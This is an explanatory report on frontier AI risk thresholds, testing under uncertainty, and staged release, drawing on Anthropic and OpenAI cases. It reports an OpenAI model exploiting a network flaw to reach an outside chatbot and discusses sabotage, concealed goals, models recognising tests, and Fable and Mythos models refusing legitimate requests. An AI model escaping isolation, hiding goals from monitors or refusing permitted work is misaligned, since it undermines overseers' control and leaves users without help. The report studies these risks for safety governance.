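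Koessler and colleagues give several arguments for risk thresholds. The thresholds directly concern what the public cares about. They use the same units for different dangers, so a company can avoid spending heavily on a small biological risk while neglecting a larger cyber risk. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. The limit also leaves the company free to find cheaper or better safeguards, as long as the risk stays below it.

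The main argument against them is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst harms are rare. The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Errors also multiply. Suppose an assessor estimates the risk from Larch by multiplying the number of capable attackers, the chance that each would use it, and the chance that an attack would succeed. If each number could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. A company that wants to release a model can use this uncertainty to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step towards a harm, so that none of them controls the result.

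They recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then set its capability threshold at the level of ability where it estimates a model would exceed that risk. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the capability threshold, because evaluators can measure ability more reliably than risk. This seems the best use of poor estimates, since the company can revise the threshold openly when the estimates improve, instead of arguing about them under pressure before each release.

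Few companies seem to have taken the first step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers still mostly use capability thresholds as a substitute for risk, and often leave no safety margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 10 percent for how well it stated the level of risk that is tolerable. The framework defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm would be too high. For cyberattacks, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes calculating the probability with Bayesian networks, which represent how each factor changes the likelihood of the others. It also warns that such a number is useful only if it is tied to a decision,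 such as restricting deployment or halting development.

### When the costs are guesses

The same objection applies to the expected-cost rule, which needs a cost for a catastrophe as well as a probability. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to dangers that are both severe and highly uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how much the acceptable level of risk can depend on assumptions. It calculates the highest risk of human extinction that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept in return for the economic benefits of transformative AI. The planner accepts up to 0.28 percent if the whole risk comes at the moment AI takes over, and up to about 1.2 percent if almost all of it comes 50 years later. If the risk continues and grows as people become richer, the planner never accepts it.

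However, a developer can often choose between two rules without knowing the exact loss ratio. In the example with 1,000 models, the stricter test is better at any loss ratio above about four, so someone who puts the ratio at 10 and someone who puts it at 10,000 would choose the same test. Disagreement about the loss ratio also affects the number of clean trials required far less than disagreement about which success rate is dangerous. At a dangerous rate of 1 percent, raising the loss ratio from 100 to a million increases the number from 915 to 2,743, whereas lowering the dangerous rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent increases it a hundredfold.

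This reassurance fails if the test may be unsound. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a dangerous Larch would pass a test of any length, because it recognised the test or because the evaluators lacked an important tool. The likelihood ratio cannot fall below 1/100. With even prior odds and a loss ratio above 100, no number of clean trials would justify release. For the most severe harms, the developer would gain more from positive controls and better elicitation than from further trials, because they can lower that 1 percent.

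Ziosi and colleagues point to robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning, for cases where even rough probabilities are unavailable. Planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that does acceptably well in most of them. Its value for AI releases is largely untested.

### Who bears the costs

The case for caution depends on how much harm a needless restriction does, and much of that harm may fall on defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually has to wait.

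Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute for an unreleased AI model at a constant rate λ. Releasing the model now raises a group's expected capability at a later time t by the model's full benefit to that group times e^(−λt), the probability that the group would not have found a substitute by then. At Commey's baseline rates, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. One year after release, the expected gain is therefore 39 percent of the full benefit for these attackers and 50 percent for these defenders. It is nearly the full benefit for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. Withholding the model therefore mainly stops these less skilled attackers, but defenders also lose some of the benefit. Which effect is larger depends on quantities that nobody has measured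 well, and each of the four release policies Commey compares is best under some assumptions.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) finds less reason to think that a public release helps defenders. It models a race in which defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. Giving both sides better models, from GPT-4o up to Claude Mythos Preview, reduced the defenders' losses only from 13.8 to 13.2 units, and attacks became more frequent. Losses fell to 9.5 when the defenders had Mythos Preview and the attackers had the previous model. The success rates behind these figures came from GPT-5.1 playing a panel of security experts, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But early access has helped defenders in practice, as Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with Mythos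 Preview. Helping defenders is therefore a much stronger argument for giving them access to a model than for releasing it to everyone at once.

A false clearance mostly harms people who had no part in the decision, such as patients at a hospital hit by a cyberattack. A developer can usually lift a needless restriction after more testing, but it cannot undo a false clearance once it has published the weights. The loss ratio should therefore be higher for an open-weight release than for the same model offered only through the developer's interface.

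A developer that considers only its own losses will choose a loss ratio that is too low. Suppose a false clearance does society 100 times as much harm as a needless restriction, but the developer bears only 5 percent of the harm from a false clearance and all of the harm from a restriction. Its own loss ratio is then 5. With even prior odds and a dangerous rate of 1 percent, it would clear the model after 320 clean trials, while society's ratio of 100 would require 915. Needless restrictions also harm customers and defenders, which narrows the gap, though the developer at least hears from its customers.

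Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than the companies. Freese (2026) argues in *The Threshold Problem* that this decision is political, however mathematical the threshold looks, and that the person making it may have billions invested in going ahead. Kaur recommends that developers publish the loss ratio and prior odds behind each safety claim. Outsiders could then see how a company weighed their losses against its own.

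## When tests cannot show which side of a threshold a model is on

A developer that has chosen its confidence level, safety margin and loss ratio can still finish testing with a range that spans the threshold. Further tests may narrow the range, but in the meantime the developer has to treat the model as being on one side or the other. Precautionary classification means applying a threshold's safeguards when the developer has not established that the model has crossed it but cannot rule that out. In effect, the developer acts as if the model's true ability were at the upper bound of the range.

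A company can plan for a model to reach a threshold before testing it. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. Its models' scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27 to 76 percent between August and November 2025, and it expected the trend to continue. Decisions are harder when a model has been tested and the results are still inconclusive.

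### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had not used on any earlier model. These safeguards are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but its policy required the safeguards for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below it.

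Most of the company's tests were rule-out evaluations, in which a low score shows that a model is below the threshold. A few were rule-in evaluations, in which a high score shows that a model has crossed it. Rule-in evaluations are much harder and usually involve human participants. If a model scores too high on the easier tests to be ruled out and too low on the harder ones to be ruled in, the tests cannot show which side of the threshold it is on.

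The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Anthropic reports that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, with average scores of 25 percent for the control group, 42 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released at the same time) and 63 percent with Opus 4. Sonnet 4 raised the score by a factor of 1.70, and Opus 4 by a factor of 2.53.

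Anthropic had decided that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that a factor of 5 or more (or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8) would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

A rough calculation supports that caution. Anthropic reports the control and Opus 4 scores as plus or minus 13 points each. If that is the spread of scores among about nine people in each group, the 95 percent interval for the factor runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a margin of error on the averages, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Either way, the trial could not rule out a factor above 2.8.

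The upper limit of 5 was badly chosen for this trial because the factor could not have reached it. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude 4 You* that five times a control score of 25 percent is 125 percent. Even if everyone using Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the factor would have been only 4. The post quotes a reply that the company measures uplift in many ways and knows this metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out".

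In two other tests, AI agents had to plan the design and laboratory work for acquiring a virus. A score below 50 percent would rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and a score above 80 percent would count as evidence that it had. The table compares the results of these tests with those of the trial.

| Test | Low-risk result | High-risk result | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
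| Weapons-planning trial | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |

Anthropic did not decide either case on the limits alone. Opus 4 was on the low-risk side in the trial, but Anthropic restricted it. Sonnet 4 was above the rule-out score on both virology tasks, but Anthropic released it with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, noting that it was below the rule-in score. Other evidence helped separate the two models. Deloitte's specialists questioned each model over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, while Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they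 had tested before.

Some results were more reassuring. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well below the 27 that would have caused concern, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Everyone in the planning trial made at least one critical error. Anthropic could have waited for better evidence, but it noted that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold.

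Anthropic chose to apply the safeguards to Opus 4 because they were ready. After releasing its previous model, it had decided to use them for the next one even if it hadn't shown they were necessary, partly to get practice before they became essential. They included classifiers (AI models that check requests and answers and block help with biological weapons) and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. The safeguards used some extra computing power and blocked some requests from legitimate users. Anthropic said it might remove them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

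### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic was uncertain about a different threshold, and handled the uncertainty differently. A model would cross this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an affirmative case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

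The tests for AI research had been becoming less useful for some time. In May 2025, Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts at a programming task that Anthropic used to rule out a lower level of ability. This was above the 20 percent limit, so Anthropic stopped using the task for that purpose. By the time of Opus 4.6, the more difficult tests had the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the scores below which the tests alone could rule out the threshold.

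Anthropic nevertheless determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It based this judgement mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on an employee survey. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Employees who work with a model every day may be better than any benchmark at judging whether it could replace a junior colleague. But a survey of their opinions has no known error rate. Nobody has run a positive control by testing whether the same employees would recognise a model known to be above the threshold. They also work for the company that wants to release the model. Passing the rule-out tests led to stronger safeguards in May 2025, but in February 2026 it led Anthropic to rely on a different kind of evidence.

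The company didn't rely on that evidence alone. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and to write it to the standard the threshold would require. It could then meet the main requirement without deciding whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that does much of a company's research could distort safety results or hide weaknesses in code. The report puts the risk at "very low but not negligible".

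Anthropic first argues that its training methods are unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals. Testing found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6, and Anthropic thinks the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such tests. It also argues that the model could not do serious damage under the company's monitoring, because it has too little ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans. Anthropic admits that its case is weaker for a model that behaves dangerously only in rare situations.

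This approach avoids one upper bound on what the model can do but depends on others. The company no longer needs to show that Opus 4.6 cannot replace a researcher, but it does need to show that the model cannot conceal its goals or carry out a complicated plan unnoticed.

METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is useful evidence, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model. A developer that relies on evidence from public use has to accept the risk of release before it can get that evidence.

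### Astra

OpenAI was at first similarly unsure about Astra, though it later reached a finding. On the evening of 6 August 2026, the company concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

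Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the decision the next day. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, so the company could not finish Astra first and add the safeguards later.

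OpenAI also restricted training more widely that summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It gave two reasons, the preliminary evidence about Astra and the separate incident in which other models had broken into Hugging Face. The two-week pause was already over, so it must have begun before the decision about Astra on 6 August and was therefore a response to the break-in more than to doubt about a threshold. The new monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored.

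Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. It also reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI wrote in its announcement that day only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Precautionary classifications are easy to misread this way because the company's actions look the same as they would if it had found that the model met the threshold.

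By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026). The automated tests contributed less to that conclusion than their scores suggest. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling another flaw from its training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the same engine. Astra did much better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

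The strongest evidence came from laboratory tests on real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how experts gave the model a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering any ideas. In 29 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find flaws in a well-protected operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

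OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" such systems, and the experts' two examples do not prove that. The outside testing company Irregular found further unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI judged that the successes were broad enough to meet the definition. It had already applied the stronger safeguards, so if it was wrong, the result was a needless restriction.

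OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place. It released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first announcement, and limited who could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

In biology, Astra received only a precautionary classification. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory knowledge to help decide whether a model reaches its High threshold. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated each score counting every refusal as correct. It calls the result a conservative upper bound.

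| Test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests when refusals were counted as correct, and on two when they were not. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High, and noted that laboratory trials might eventually change this conclusion. Two of the tests that Astra passed may also soon stop being useful, because recent models score so highly on them.

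### Why similar doubts led to different actions

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Astra (cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in doubt | Helping people with basic training to make weapons | Replacing an entry-level AI researcher | Attacking many well-protected systems |
| Company's position | Not determined | Not crossed | Not ruled out, then crossed |
| Main consequence of crossing | Stronger safeguards, already prepared | A written case about misalignment | Safeguards during development, partly unfinished |
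| Action | Release with the safeguards | Release with a sabotage report | Pause some work, then release with limits |

Much of the difference comes from what each company would have had to do if its model had crossed the threshold. Suppose wrongly clearing Larch would cause a loss of 100 units. If safeguards are ready and applying them needlessly would lose only 1 unit, then under the expected-cost rule the developer should apply them whenever the chance that Larch is dangerous is above about 1 percent. If the developer would instead have to stop training, and stopping needlessly would lose 20 units, it should stop only when that chance is above about 17 percent. A developer can therefore make caution easier to choose by building safeguards early, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.

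Anthropic could also avoid deciding whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, because the main consequence of crossing was having to write a document, which it could do without admitting that the model had crossed. OpenAI could not do the same with Astra. If Astra was Critical, developing it without protections was itself dangerous, and a report would not have reduced the danger.

The tests available for each capability also differed. An attack on a browser either works or fails, and experts can check the result on a computer they control. Astra took 12 more hours of work to answer the objection that the first browser had been too easy to attack. Evaluators cannot settle the biological question this way, because nobody can safely or legally ask a novice to make a weapon. They have to use harmless substitutes and argue about how well these represent the real task. To learn whether a model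 can do a researcher's whole job, a company would have to give the model that job for months.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", because the quick tests that its models now passed could not show whether the risk was low or high. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models are also available by the time such studies finish.

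One of the quick tests is a difficult set of virology questions on which experts averaged 22.1 percent. Anthropic treated a model that matched them as having reached the limit, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed that level before Opus 4 came out. Astra gets fewer than two-thirds of the questions right, so they can still show that one model knows more than another. But a score far above the experts' average cannot support a claim that the model lacks their knowledge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most of AI companies' publicly described multiple-choice tests had quickly become saturated, meaning that models scored close to the maximum.

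Laboratory trials are closer to the real task, but they take much longer. A slow trial can show that current models are dangerous, but it can rarely show that they are safe, because stronger models may come out before it ends. Suppose a trial of Larch takes nine months, and Larch's developer releases a stronger model every three months. If people who use Larch do much better in the laboratory than people without it, the newer models are probably at least as helpful. If they do no better, the newer models could still be dangerous.

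The developer could try to extend a reassuring result to the newer models by adding an allowance for nine months of growth, but it would need to know how a gain on a general scale, such as the Epoch index, changes a novice's success in the laboratory. Anthropic says it is unsure how the benefit measured in its tests translates to the real world, and uses a probabilistic model for its best estimates. It is also unsure how much practical skill matters compared with knowledge. Experts generally think practical skill is important, but some believe people overstate it as a barrier.

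While this uncertainty lasts, a provisional classification can become permanent. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might return Opus 4 to the weaker safeguards, but its successors were more capable, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says the company will maintain or improve those protections, so whether Opus 4 itself had crossed the threshold no longer makes much practical difference.

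Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would convince other companies and governments to act too. A precautionary classification provides much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one company was uncertain and chose to be careful. A rival that would rather not take the same precautions can reasonably reply that nobody has demonstrated the danger.

### How Anthropic changed its thresholds

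Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after its statement about Opus 4.6. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't.

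The two lists are similar for models that could help with known biological weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ much more for models that could automate AI research. For these models, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access, up to the chief executive, could not use them to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, central records of all important development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot guarantee how safe such advanced models will be.

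Version 3.4 also changed the thresholds for AI research. Since March 2025 the policy had contained two, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher and the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. The new version has one, which is much closer to the higher of those two. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress reaches twice its baseline rate, the automation of research is a plausible main cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster growth. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect or the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, whichever is higher.

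The company revised this definition twice within five months. In version 3.1, released in April, it clarified that progress itself must double, not just researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, released in July, it addressed the case where AI does a large share of the research but overall progress stays constant or slows because other sources of progress are diminishing. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed in that case, even though progress might be far faster than it would be without AI. It explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

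The revised threshold may be no easier to test than the old one. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, but the interval was 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be well below or above a doubling. Even with a precise figure, Anthropic would have to decide how much of the increase came from automated research and how much from extra staff or computing power.

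For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, the 2025 threshold was a model that could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. The current wording, from version 3.3 (May 2026), covers a model that could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. It is hard to tell whether this change raised or lowered the threshold. Replacing a leading specialist is more demanding than giving substantial help, but the team, with a few million dollars and some recent PhDs, is a weaker starting point than a state programme.

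Older revisions also show that a developer can reduce what a threshold requires without moving the threshold. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability did not automatically require ASL-3 safeguards, and made it a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. It argued that, for the weapons threat in question, outsiders were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by stealing it.

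### When a rival goes first

Another company's decision can also weaken a threshold. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall situation has changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

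The reasoning is that restricting a model does little good if attackers can use an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But if several companies reason this way in turn, each might conclude that its own release adds little to what is already available, while together they make dangerous help easier to get. Wallace and colleagues warned of a similar build-up from open-weight releases. OpenAI would also have to judge what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, probably with less information than it has about its own model.

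Anthropic's policy commits it to more caution in certain competitive situations. The strongest commitments apply only once it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If it then has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

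Neither commitment covers the case where a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic considers this case likely enough to prepare for, and gives it as the reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but has not promised to. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals already create similar risks, it must explain the comparison and state the risk from its own models in absolute terms. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the decision.

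### Whether a movable threshold still binds

Anthropic defends the rewrite first by pointing to how little anyone knew in 2023, when it wrote the first thresholds and language models were mostly used for chat. The thresholds proved far more ambiguous in practice than it had expected. Some of the strongest safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to implement. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have made the higher safety levels easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It preferred to admit the problem before its models reached those levels.

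Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 essay on if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, has also defended the change. Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, take a more qualified view. They describe an incentive for companies to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold when the consequences would be very burdensome. This is a serious argument for the new approach, because a company has less reason to understate a risk if reporting it won't force the company to stop.

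Mowshowitz and other critics object that a threshold does not bind a company that moves it whenever its models come near. The case of Opus 4.6 partly supports this objection. Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the entry-level researcher threshold, so the company relied on staff opinion, and two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. Much of the value of an if-then commitment is that outsiders can predict what the company will do, but someone who had planned around the 2023 or 2025 version of the policy could not have predicted what Anthropic would do in 2026.

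Some revisions, however, have added requirements. Anthropic must now publish a risk report covering all its public models every three to six months. It must analyse the risk of misaligned models even if none has crossed the threshold for automated research, so part of what the old threshold would have required is now routine. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review. OpenAI's planned changes to its framework would also extend some safeguards to earlier stages of training. These additions give outsiders more to examine, but they do not specify a result that would make either company stop.

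It also matters who approves a revision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safety level Opus 4.6 required. The same two officers propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. A company in this position could correct a bad threshold without weakening its commitment by judging every model already in training under both the old and new definitions and applying the stricter result. The new definition alone would apply only to later models, whose test results nobody had seen when the company wrote that definition.

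## Releasing a model with limits on access and use

A developer that cannot rule out that a model is above a capability threshold has options between releasing it to everyone and withholding it. The developer can restrict the model to its own staff or to organisations it has checked. It can also offer the model to anyone but block certain requests or pass them to a weaker model. These limits don't change the model's capability, so the upper bound on that capability stays the same. But they reduce the harm if the model turns out to be above the threshold, so the developer can act on a looser bound.

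The expected-cost rule shows how much looser. Suppose safeguards let through a share q of the harm that a dangerous model would otherwise cause. The cost of a false clearance is then multiplied by q, and the developer can release Larch if

odds of danger ≤ 1 / (loss ratio × q).

With a loss ratio of 100 and no safeguards, the probability that Larch is dangerous must be below about 1 percent. If safeguards stop 95 percent of the harm, q is 0.05 and the developer can accept odds of 1 to 5, a probability of about 17 percent. But if the safeguards stop only half of the harm, the limit should have been 1 to 50, and the developer's limit was ten times too high. The decision now depends on estimates of both the model's ability and how well the safeguards work.

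### From research to open weights

The further a model spreads, the less its developer can undo and the stronger its evidence must be.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A few researchers, in an isolated system | Almost everything, unless the model gets out | The isolation holds, even if the bound on ability is very loose |
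| Staff use | Employees, often with the internet and company code within the model's reach | Access, but not leaked data or damage to systems | The model stays within its instructions, and monitors catch it if it does not |
| Selected outsiders | People or organisations the developer has vetted | Future access, but not what users have already learned | The vetting works, and users protect their accounts |
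| General access with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Future access; the developer can also tighten the filters | Either the bound is below the threshold, or the safeguards stop determined strangers |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | Nothing | The bound holds after further training by attackers, for as long as copies exist |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the same path in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review assesses both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

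During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. On 20 September, a model working on a search task exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and its systems automatically halt a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

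Letting staff use the model is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore depends more on the model's own good behaviour. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it does, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work.

Limited use also reveals failures that tests miss, before customers encounter them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a small number of staff tried out a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

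Being able to withdraw a model prevents more harm when the harm builds up slowly. Suppose criminals could profit from Larch for 24 months before better models replaced it, with harm building up evenly. A developer that noticed the misuse and withdrew Larch after one month would prevent 23/24 of the harm. If the harm comes from a single use, such as obtaining working instructions for a weapon, withdrawal a month later may prevent none of it. Reversible access therefore justifies a looser bound for ordinary cybercrime than for biological weapons.

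### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Mozilla made 271 fixes to Firefox using this kind of early access.

The cost of running the model, as well as its danger, was an obstacle to a wider release. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model is "very expensive" to run and that the company is working to make it more efficient before any general release. This makes the restriction harder to interpret as a measure of Anthropic's caution. It also means that the restriction did less harm if it was needless, because many of the people it excluded could not have afforded the model.

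On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that Fable 5 passes sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It does the same with requests that look like attempts to train another model on Fable 5's answers (distillation).

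Passing a request to a weaker model is less of a problem for a legitimate user than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer. The developer can therefore make the filter more sensitive with less harm to customers. But every request the filter catches goes to Opus 4.8, including those from attackers, so Anthropic also needs evidence that Opus 4.8 cannot give attackers dangerous help. This bound on Opus 4.8's capability is easier to defend, because the model is less capable and Anthropic has more experience with it.

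Users still complained about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, including their cost and their tendency to refuse legitimate requests, and Anthropic had updated the models by September to address these criticisms, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Different limits for different users

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had classified as Critical for cybersecurity, to the general public on 3 September 2026. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of requests that could serve either attack or defence.

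Users with different levels of access can therefore do different things with the same weights. OpenAI used Daybreak Blue access when it measured Astra's published scores for developing attacks, so the scores show what an approved user can do with the model. An ordinary user should be able to do less, but how much less depends on the safeguards.

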